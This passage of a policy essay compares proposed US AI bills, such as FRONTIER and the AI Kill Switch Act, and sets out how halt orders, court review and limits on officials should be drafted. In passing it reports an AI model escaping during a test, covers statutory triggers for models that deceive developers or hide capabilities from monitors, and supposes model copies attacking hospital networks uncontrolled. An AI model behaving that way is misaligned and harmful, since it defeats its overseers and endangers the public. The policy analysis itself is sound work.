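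Developers have also asked for regulation. In June, Amodei called for a power to block dangerous models, but the draft bill Anthropic later circulated to lawmakers was less ambitious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Congress should judge a developer's draft by its clauses, whatever the developer has said in public.

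### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

**Reporting duties** give officials information they lack. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would make developers report stolen model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This would give officials little new discretion, since a report does not let them stop anything. But they would receive sensitive information about companies they may dislike. A duty written into statute would also survive a change of president, unlike the reporting order that Biden issued in 2023 and Trump revoked.

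**Outside audits** check whether a company's reports are true. Under the July FRONTIER text, the largest developers would each hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is partly a value judgment, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to favor the developer. Officials would also have some leverage because they license the auditors. The bill would give auditors broad immunity from lawsuits and exempt their reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk, so outsiders would find it hard to spot a lenient auditor.

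**Government testing** removes the auditor's financial motive. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft released in December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test. The Commerce Department's testing center has $10 million a year. Split among five labs, that would pay for about eight specialists per lab at $250,000 each. Officials would also choose which models to test first and for how long, and the testers would answer to a politician.

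**Emergency halt orders** are for models that officials already have reason to consider dangerous. Officials must decide quickly and on incomplete evidence, so they have a lot of discretion, though less if the law offers milder steps than a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would let officials slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it off completely. But no order can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies.

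**Licensing before release** addresses that last problem by having officials examine the model while they can still keep it from spreading. It also reverses the burden, since the developer must satisfy officials before it can sell the model. This would let an official hurt a company just by not acting on its application, whereas a halt power would require him to sign an order that a judge can review. Congress could make approval automatic after a deadline, but an understaffed office would then approve models it had never examined. Licensing once had support in the industry, including open advocacy from OpenAI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the emerging consensus has since centered on published safety frameworks, in which each developer states how it will handle severe risks.

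**Control of the pace of development** is meant to address the danger that AI systems may improve their successors faster than people can check them, which no test of a single model would reveal. The SAFE draft would let the testing center require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them. An input such as computing power is easy to measure, but capabilities can still grow under a limit on it because researchers can get more out of the same chips. Limiting capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but someone has to choose the test that defines them. Officials with this power could decide which lab leads the industry without ever finding that a model was dangerous.

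**Public ownership** would remove the conflict between safety and profit and give officials control over everything the company does. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to submit models to the Energy Department "for potential nationalization" before deploying them commercially. Buying a single company worth $3 trillion would cost over two-fifths of annual federal spending. If the government owned every leading lab, no private one would be left to refuse a president's request.

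### The five bills compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised that bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with the bipartisan SAFE draft and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

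The FRONTIER column below follows the July text, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), except where it mentions the revision. The figures for the kill switch bill come from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Those for the June draft come from DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A dash marks a point that these accounts leave out, though the bill may still contain such a provision.

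| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act (July) | SAFE AI Act (December draft) | MONITOR Act (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Auditors refer violations; federal and some state attorneys general sue | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in Commerce |
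| Trigger | Breach of reporting or audit duties | Imminent catastrophic risk | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Internal or external deployment; emergencies | Release of an advanced model |
| Standard | "Acceptable levels" of mitigation of catastrophic risk | Written finding of a risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Catastrophic harm, with details left to agency rules | Government safety standards | Official approval, drawing on private verifiers |
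| Duration | Reporting and audit duties end after three years | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | — | — | No release until approved |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order; criminal if willful | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying a shutdown order | Civil penalties; liability for models' unintended acts against third parties | — |
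| Start date | — | Main rules due in 180 days | — | Halt orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | — |
| State law | Blocks state laws on AI model development for three years | Blocks new state duties on frontier safety reports and audits; the revision leaves stronger state laws alone | — | States may go further | Leaves stronger state laws alone |

The July FRONTIER text contains the most carefully limited halt power among those with available details. The Secretary must state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Larkspur, the invented company whose model the government shut down 25 days before an election, would have had a much better case under these rules, because a minor flaw shared with two rivals would be unlikely to threaten 50 lives. But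 a provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination" and lasts 45 days, so the model could still have been off on election day.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave a different reason, the possible diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could send the same letter and say the new law did not apply.

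The definition of the trigger is also loose. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, the Secretary does not have to find that a disaster is near.

The bills also differ in which companies they cover. FRONTIER's emergency power covers anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The kill switch bill would generally cover systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a well-funded lab that kept its best model for internal research and sold nothing. FRONTIER lets officials raise its computing threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers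 learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the bill would cover fewer of them each year.

Even the larger fines may not deter a leading developer. If a model earns $50 million a day, a company that defied a shutdown order and paid the kill switch bill's maximum fine of $20 million would still take in $30 million. Under FRONTIER, the fine for the same conduct is half as large, but executives would also risk prosecution, which they would probably fear more.

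None of these bills would have fully addressed the Hugging Face incident. MONITOR's license applies at release, and OpenAI had not released one of the models. SAFE would require testing before a company uses a model internally, but the escape happened during a test. The kill switch bill would have required OpenAI to be able to stop the models and to preserve their weights and activity records for investigators, and FRONTIER would have required a report. These modest duties fit what went wrong better than a license does.

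Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the December bills, but they see the 18-month wait for most of its duties as its biggest problem. Officials need time to consult the public on rules and hire evaluators. But the power to issue halt orders takes effect sooner, so for over a year the Secretary could stop models without the evaluators who should inform that decision.

The treatment of state law also affects how easily officials could abuse a new power. If a president overlooks violations by a company he favors, state officials may be the only ones left who can act, though companies understandably want one set of rules instead of fifty. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its effect on state laws is so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good. He argues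 for fixing it. The July FRONTIER text blocked new state duties but preserved part of the states' check on the president by letting state attorneys general enforce its penalties. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the July text for giving employees no way to report violations.

### The case against

Londono of the Cato Institute wants a light-touch law that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. He thinks the new Congress has a good chance of passing one, because many members want to regulate AI but any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light rules. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Delaying an American model by a month reduces its maker's sales and gives foreign developers a month to catch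 up. Such a delay is easiest to justify for models that could cause mass casualties, and hardest for one no more capable than models people can already download.

Regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain, because a lab with billions in revenue can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor may not be able to. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to avoid this by reserving ongoing assessments for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers above the computing threshold would mostly have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Industry critics had objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their objection to data sharing had merit, because a file describing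 a model's dangerous abilities and its defenses would be very useful to a spy.

A more basic objection is that officials do not know enough to use these powers well. Tests can miss dangerous abilities or make harmless ones look dangerous. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will lose his job, but few people will notice the medical research that a needless delay held up. Agencies that license products therefore tend toward caution, and that tendency would be worse with AI because the science of testing it is so young.

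The danger of misuse is a good reason to reject a broad power, but it is a weak argument for leaving the law as it is, because officials did not need a new law to act in June.

These objections are strongest against licensing and control of the pace of development, where officials' errors or favoritism can do great harm and are hard to prove. The case for controlling pace also depends on whether AI will soon speed up its own development so much that inspectors cannot keep up. If it does, testing models one at a time will fail, and some limit on speed may be the only rule that works. Otherwise, a limit would hold back useful products for little gain. Congress could require developers to report how much of their research AI performs, which would help answer this question and burden them far less than a limit would.

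### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, the same as 30 days of fines under the American kill switch bill.

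The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model. Before the Commission requests a measure, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. Anthropic also gave the Commerce Department security commitments, but only after its models had become unavailable. The European procedure allows the two sides to negotiate on the record before the Commission acts.

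European drafters were less careful about the recall power. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A recall doesn't require that finding. It need only be "necessary and appropriate", and the article sets no time limit on it. EU courts can partly make up for this, because developers can challenge such measures there and EU law requires them to be proportionate.

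The Commission investigates, decides and fines, a combination that would worry an American lawyer. But its 27 commissioners decide collectively, and no national leader can dismiss them. An American version of Article 93 that gave the Commission's role to a cabinet secretary would lose both protections.

### A secretary, a commission or a court

For most of the last century, Congress would have protected a power like this by giving it to an independent commission with members from both parties, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming misconduct. A trial judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but that September the Supreme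 Court let the president keep her out while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. The government asked the Court to overrule the 1935 decision in that case, and at oral argument in December 2025, most justices seemed ready to side with the president.

Congress should therefore design any AI commission assuming that a president can fire its members. A commission would still have some value because several people would have to vote and dissenters could publish their reasons, but a president who can fire dissenters will soon have a commission that agrees with him.

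A cabinet secretary can act within hours, which matters if a model is attacking computer networks, and voters know which president to hold responsible. The choice of department matters less than who controls the evidence. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary would issue the halt orders and also appoint the official who licenses the auditors. The kill switch bill separates the roles a little, because Homeland Security would decide and Commerce, which has the testing center, would only be consulted. A disagreement between the two departments would at least leave a record, although the president can fire both secretaries.

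Judges are the only decision-makers in this group whom the president cannot fire. The Taft–Hartley Act, which Truman declined to use in the steel dispute, gives them a role in emergencies. A president who wants to stop a strike first gets a report from a board of inquiry, then has the attorney general ask a federal court for an injunction. The judge must find that the strike would endanger national health or safety, and the law limits the injunction to 80 days. In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld one that sent half a million steelworkers back to work.

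Courts cannot monitor models or start an investigation of one on their own, and few judges can assess a claim about hacking ability without help. But judges can ask whether the government tested comparable models, whether the company had a chance to fix the flaw, and why a narrower order would not be enough. The Commerce Department would have had difficulty answering those questions in June.

The best arrangement is to let the Secretary halt a model for a few days on his own authority, then require him to persuade a judge to extend the order. If he does not go to court, the halt ends. Under the July FRONTIER text, by contrast, the order stays in force unless the company gets it lifted or time runs out. Requiring the government to go to court would not save every company from a bad order, since some judges readily accept a national security judgment, as the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic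 shows. But the Secretary would know when he signed the order that he had to produce evidence within days.

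## Writing the limits into the statute

A limit on a power binds only if a judge can tell whether the official kept to it. A rule that an order ends after seven days unless a court extends it is therefore stronger than a duty to "act proportionately". Anyone can check whether seven days have passed, but the official who signed an order will almost always consider it proportionate.

Two House bills from July 2026 show the difference. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a careful procedure for halt orders but would bar nearly all court challenges for the first weeks. It was introduced with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is shorter and looser, and sets no end date for an order.

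The table contrasts weak wording with wording that would bind. The numbers are a proposal, and Congress could reasonably choose others.

| Clause | Weak wording | Wording that binds |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "AI systems that threaten national security" | The order names one developer and each model version it covers |
| Trigger | "A serious risk" | In a test with a published method, the model gave working help with a listed type of attack, beyond what public sources or models outside US control provide; or the model has escaped its developer's control |
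| Findings | "The Secretary shall consider relevant evidence" | The order states the facts and attaches the testers' signed report, unaltered |
| Proof | "Adequate evidence" | To extend a halt, the Secretary must prove that the trigger is more likely than not met |
| Least restrictive measure | "Proportionate action" | The Secretary must name each milder step and show why it would fail |
| Notice and cure | "Notice where practicable" | The developer gets 72 hours and the steps to reproduce the fault, unless the Secretary certifies what harm would occur in that time |
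| Duration | "Until the risk has passed" | The halt ends after 7 days unless a court extends it, by up to 30 days at a time and 90 days in all |
| Compensation | "The Secretary may compensate" | The United States shall pay the developer's losses if a court finds that the order broke this Act |
| Speech and politics | "Nothing in this Act limits First Amendment rights" | If the developer's speech, politics, lawsuits or refusal of contract terms contributed to the order, the order is void unless the Secretary proves by clear and convincing evidence that he would have issued it anyway |

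### Target and trigger

A halt order should apply to a model, because an order against a company lets officials punish it by halting everything it sells. FRONTIER requires the Secretary to name the model, but unless the Secretary says otherwise, the order also covers modified versions and any later model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs. Without such a rule, a developer could make a trivial change and relaunch the model under a new name. But labs often train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, so the order could also halt a successor that lacks the fault. A better clause would cover a successor only if it fails the same test as the original model.

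The kill switch bill requires the Homeland Security Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, considering any factors the Secretary finds relevant. This would let the Secretary rewrite the definitions to target particular companies.

The bill's trigger is both too broad and too narrow. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text would let the Secretary act once a model had concealed "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system, even if nobody was hurt. Yet the Secretary could not act before an incident, so a test showing that a model on sale could help someone make a pathogen would not be enough. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the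 Hugging Face break-in did not count.

In a Brookings commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose limiting regulation at first to risks in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control that officials can clearly state and measure. They criticize thresholds based purely on computing power as arbitrary. Such a threshold is still useful for deciding who must file reports, because a company knows in advance whether it will cross it, but crossing it is a poor reason to halt anything.

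A raw capability score would not work either, because the leading American models already complete most of the steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, and a trigger set at that level would halt all of them. The test should measure what an ordinary user can get from a model despite its safeguards, and how much that adds to what he could get elsewhere. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, proposes that before a halt, officials show that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. If it is, a halt pushes users toward models that no American authority can patch or switch off.

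FRONTIER has a weaker version of this rule. It excludes only information publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", so the eight other models that could write the same attack code as Fable 5 would not have helped Anthropic. Congress could also require the Secretary to treat American models that fail the same test alike, or explain in writing why he does not.

### Findings and proof

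Besides written reasons, FRONTIER requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who publishes no methods never has to prepare an assessment. Congress should set a deadline for publishing them and prohibit extending a halt without a test unless the model is already doing harm.

The Secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but can act without the under secretary's agreement. That is reasonable, since someone has to decide, but the testers' report should go to the court unedited. If that had been the rule in June, and if Anthropic's account is right, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to give the court his own testing center's favorable view of Fable 5's safeguards.

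FRONTIER requires the Secretary to show at the developer's hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for temporarily suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard is fair for a halt of a few days, but for a longer one, the Secretary should have to show that his claim is more likely true than not.

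The statute must also say what the Secretary has to prove to halt a model. Suppose a model creates a 5% chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, an expected loss of 5,000 lives. The Secretary could not halt this model if he had to prove that the attack was more likely than not. He should have to prove facts that experts can check, for example that the model can design the weapon needed for the attack and that its safeguards fail. Congress would already have decided, in the statute's trigger, that those facts justify a halt.

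### Milder steps and a chance to fix the fault

Under FRONTIER, the Secretary may issue a narrow order that restricts one group of users, one purpose or one means of access, or that restricts use only where a named safeguard is missing. But the bill does not require him to choose a narrow order over a total shutdown. The kill switch bill's list of possible corrections is more helpful, as it includes disabling one capability and moving hospitals or utilities to an earlier version. The statute could rank those corrections by severity and require the Secretary to explain why every option milder than the one he chose would fail.

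Software companies already have a procedure for faults of this kind. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a set time to repair it, and the flaw is published or escalated only if the company fails to fix it in time. Maldonado would apply this procedure to ways around a model's safeguards and rate their severity on a common scale. Maldonado also notes that the partial return of Mythos 5 proves narrower options existed.

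FRONTIER gives developers notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, but it sets no minimum time for this and does not require officials to share their evidence before the order. A company cannot fix its model if it is told only that the model is dangerous. The Secretary may skip notice if he decides the danger is too close, but he must then give his reasons in writing. Requiring him to name the harm he expects within 72 hours would make this exception harder to use routinely.

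### Duration and compensation

FRONTIER's 45-day and 90-day limits are weaker than they look, because the Secretary can renew a final order each time he makes a new finding. He must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, and he must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Those are good clauses, but he judges whether the developer has met the conditions, while a fixed end date would not depend on anyone's judgment.

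Neither bill provides compensation, and the Constitution probably would not require it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as automatically a taking of property, so a week without a product is unlikely to qualify. If Congress wants companies to recover anything, it has to write a duty to pay into the statute. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Court held that a law saying the government "shall pay" health insurers created a debt they could sue for, even though Congress had not appropriated the money.

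Compensation should depend on fault. A developer whose model was dangerous should bear its own losses, as a carmaker does in a recall. But if a model earns $50 million a day and the Secretary halts it for a week without the evidence the Act requires, the company has lost $350 million in revenue through an official's error. A Secretary might hesitate to halt a dangerous model for fear that the government would have to compensate the developer. Limiting payment to orders that broke the Act, and exempting those that met its requirements but proved mistaken, would reduce that fear. Congress would have to name customers separately if it wanted them to recover losses too.

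### A ban on retaliation

A statute can add to the First Amendment's protection by changing who has to prove what, while a general promise to respect free speech adds nothing. In an ordinary retaliation case, the company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. Under the law protecting federal whistleblowers, an employee has to show only that a disclosure contributed to the punishment, and can do so by proving that the boss knew of it and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

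That rule suits halt orders because the government holds the evidence of motive. The list of protected conduct should include refusing contract terms, since the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal as a lawful reason for excluding it, separate from its speech. A company could abuse the clause by criticizing the president whenever it expected trouble. But that would help it little if its model was clearly dangerous, because the Secretary would have the evidence to meet the higher standard easily.

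### How a court should review the order

Both bills send challenges to Washington, but to different courts. The kill switch bill sends them to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that normally works from the record the agency compiled. FRONTIER sends them to the federal district court, which is the better choice for a dispute about what a model can do, because a judge there can hear the testers and engineers in person. Sending every case to one court also avoids another split like the one over Anthropic.

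FRONTIER's biggest flaw is that it delays judicial review. No court may review, suspend or limit a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution, but this doesn't cover a company's claim that a particular order punishes its speech. A judge might hear that claim anyway, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to keep constitutional claims out of court. But the company would spend its first days offline arguing over whether the court could hear its case. Once the Secretary issues a final order, the court must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit, but it has no deadline to rule.

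Under the kill switch bill, a company can sue at once. Before suing, it has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if he does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. A failure to answer should instead end the halt.

Neither bill explains how a court should handle classified evidence. FRONTIER entitles the developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied" at the administrative hearing. It makes no exception for secrets, so an official with an intelligence source to protect might leave out his best evidence. A workable clause would have three parts:

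- The judge sees everything.
- The company gets an unclassified summary full enough to answer.
- Lawyers and engineers with security clearances see the rest under a protective order.

Courts have worked under rules like these. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. In criminal cases, judges can let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary. In January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale or shutdown, it relied on the public record, although the government had also filed classified evidence.

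FRONTIER lets the court set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge who thinks the Secretary is probably wrong must still uphold the order if his reasoning is sensible. Congress can instead have the judge decide without deference what the Act means, whether the test results are genuine and whether the motive was lawful, but give weight to the government's view of what a foreign army might do with the model.

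The last choice is whether the order stays in force during the case, as it does under both bills unless a court suspends it. Suspending an order whenever a company sues would let any developer keep a dangerous model running by filing a complaint. A halt that lapses on its own after seven days avoids this problem and also prevents an order from staying in force for the whole case. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit should be able to extend a halt for three days, and for longer only if it finds that the government will probably win.

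### Closing the other routes

Limits in a new statute will achieve little if officials can use older powers instead. Beier and MacCarthy warn that the executive branch will "inevitably ignore" the new law if it can use export letters to bypass it. They want Congress to hold export directives to the same standards as the rest of the AI framework. Days after the June shutdown, the Cato Institute also called for limits on the whole range of executive powers that officials could use against AI developers, including emergency declarations and tariffs.

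The clause that makes FRONTIER's procedure exclusive covers the president by name, but officials can avoid it by citing a ground other than imminent catastrophic risk. Whether the clause applies should depend on what an order does: "No officer of the United States, including the President, may use any other law to suspend or restrict the use of a frontier model by persons in the United States."

That wording needs exceptions, or it would block ordinary law enforcement. The government must be able to choose what it buys, stop shipments of model weights to China, sanction named foreigners, and enforce fraud and privacy laws. Export officials could still refuse a named foreign customer, but if their order would in practice shut out Americans, as the June letter did, they would have to use the halt procedure and go to court. Supply-chain designations need a similar rule that lets an agency keep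 a model out of its own systems but not out of a contractor's private business. Congress should also lift export law's bar on ordinary judicial review for orders concerning models.

Such a clause also needs to say that other laws can create exceptions only expressly, as the history of surveillance law shows. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorized wiretaps without the warrants that the Act required. His lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorized force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress added that only an express authorization would count. FRONTIER already includes a similar rule. Another law can authorize a restriction that FRONTIER covers only if that law "expressly refers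 to this section".

### What the Constitution allows

Free-speech law may treat different parts of a model differently. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favors restricting dangerous models, predicts that courts will protect training algorithms because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. It predicts less protection for weights, which are instructions to a machine. The paper relies mainly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a researcher challenged a requirement to get a license before publishing his encryption program. The courts treated his source code as expression, but the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling and set no binding precedent.

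A halt order raises First Amendment questions about users' speech as well as about model weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech. The Cato Institute goes further and regards AI tools themselves as speech that reflects their developers' views. It wants content-neutral standards limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. A drafter can follow that advice without deciding whether AI tools are speech. A rule against working attack code is much easier to defend than one against "harmful" answers. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that First Amendment review applied and still upheld the law, because its purpose of stopping a foreign rival from collecting data was unrelated to the content of the videos.

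Licensing raises the problem of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume prior restraint is unconstitutional, but they have tolerated some licensing systems with strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court, carry the burden of proof and get a quick decision. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models could survive as this administrative kind of restraint. A system that let officials delay a decision indefinitely would be the most likely to be struck down. Beier and MacCarthy propose treating a developer's safety audit as approved after a set time, as mergers can go ahead when the antitrust waiting period ends.

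Classifying research is much harder to justify. Mark and Scher consider it a classic prior restraint, lawful only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They look to the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain facts about nuclear weapons as secret even when private scientists discover them. Its clearest test came in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided the question. Such a rule is also hard to enforce, because a trial can reveal more of the secret. Congress would face less legal risk if it classified government-funded research and limited any rule for private research to something like a tested recipe for a weapon. A ban on publishing ways to train models more efficiently would probably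 fail, since the harm would be neither direct nor immediate.

Due process matters more for halts than for licenses. Mark and Scher see little risk in an approval system, though they advise Congress to define what a lab is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose product is already on sale could lose customers and contracts, so it has a stronger claim to notice and a hearing. In a true emergency, the government can hold the hearing after the halt, provided it does so soon.

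Courts will also expect Congress to grant the power explicitly. Mark and Scher conclude that the major questions doctrine will require new legislation, and the later tariff ruling supports their conclusion. A statute meant to reach training runs or models used only inside a lab should name them, as FRONTIER does. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Congress can partly solve this by listing the kinds of harm in the statute and letting the testing center update its test methods by public notice, with comments afterwards.

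### A halt order, day by day

Larkspur, the invented company from the election example, fares better under these clauses. As before, its model has a minor flaw that two rivals share, and its chief executive has endorsed the president's opponent. This time, day 0 is the day of the first warning, 25 days before the election. The Secretary signs his order on day 3 under both sets of rules.

| Day | Under the proposed clauses | Under the July FRONTIER text |
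|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkspur gets the testers' report and 72 hours to respond. The model stays on | Larkspur gets notice and a chance to cure, with no minimum time |
| 2 | Larkspur sends a patch and shows that two rivals have the same flaw | The same |
| 3 | The Secretary orders a halt anyway | He issues a provisional order, and Larkspur applies for a hearing that day |
| 5 | His deadline to ask a court for an extension. If he misses it, the halt ends | Larkspur cannot get a court to review his evidence |
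| 8 | The judge questions the testers and Larkspur's engineers | Larkspur waits for a hearing before the Secretary's own officer |
| 10 | The judge refuses to extend the halt, and the model returns | The model is off |
| 25 | Election day. The model has been back for 15 days | Election day. The model may still be off |
| 33 | – | The Secretary's deadline to decide. If he issues a final order, Larkspur can sue |
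| 40 | If the judge had granted 30 days, they would end here | The provisional order lapses if he has not issued a final one |
| 93 | The last possible day of any halt | A final order issued on day 33 has 30 days left, and he can renew it |

The FRONTIER column assumes that the Secretary uses all the time he has. He could decide sooner, and his hearing officer might side with Larkspur. The outcome in the other column depends on the judge. A judge who accepted thin evidence on day 10 could keep the model off through the election, although the Secretary would first have to explain under questioning why he took no action against the two rivals.

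### When hours matter

Now suppose the danger is real. At 2 a.m. hospital networks in four states start to fail, and according to the records, copies of Larkspur's model are attacking them with nobody in control. The Secretary certifies that waiting 72 hours would lead to deaths, skips the notice and signs the order. It takes effect when Larkspur receives it. The order should also bind the cloud companies that run the model once they know of it, as FRONTIER does for anyone acting in concert with the developer. Officials can then have the servers stopped even if Larkspur's engineers are asleep.

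The Secretary has to write perhaps a page before the model is shut off, and he can explain in one sentence why no milder step would work. The filing is due within 48 hours and the ruling by the seventh day, when the judge will have the hospitals' records. The order should also require Larkspur to preserve the evidence, as the kill switch bill would.

Tight limits can still cause delays in less obvious cases. An official may give a developer 72 hours to fix a flaw that turns out to be serious, and attackers may exploit it in that time. The statute should let the official skip notice when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Some dangers also take longer than a week to measure, and testers may need a month to learn whether a model really helps with a pathogen. A judge could grant one extension on strong but incomplete evidence, on condition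 that the government finishes the test before the extension ends. Even then, a judge may someday free a model that does great harm. Removing the limits would instead risk letting an official destroy a company that did nothing wrong.

### If the president ignores the limits

The wiretapping program, which ran for years despite a clause that seemed to forbid it, is good evidence for the objection that a determined executive will ignore whatever Congress writes. But the program was secret and needed only the cooperation of a few telephone companies, whereas a halt order on a popular model becomes public within hours. Truman believed he needed the steel mills for a war, yet he gave them back the day the Supreme Court ruled against him.

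Drafters can also write limits that don't depend on the president's obedience. If a halt expires automatically, he doesn't have to act to end it. An order issued outside the procedure should be void, and a company prosecuted for keeping its model running should be able to raise that as a defense. FRONTIER makes unauthorized restrictions unenforceable, but a company that defies a final order cannot challenge the order's validity in the penalty case. If a statute had provided a full defense, Anthropic's lawyers could have told the company on June 12 that it was free to keep Fable 5 available to Americans.

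No clause will stop an official from calling a company's chief executive and asking for a delay. A statute also can't restrain a president who defies court judgments, and only Congress and the voters can deal with him.

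## Setting up oversight by Congress and disclosure to the public

A court can review an order only when someone sues, and a company that has settled its dispute with the government will not sue. Congress can demand documents, withhold money and change the law without waiting for a lawsuit, but it cannot cancel an order by itself, and officials have found ways around most of its other powers. Drafters can make oversight by Congress more effective by having orders expire unless Congress approves them. They should also require officials to publish their informal requests as well as their orders.

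### How officials get around oversight

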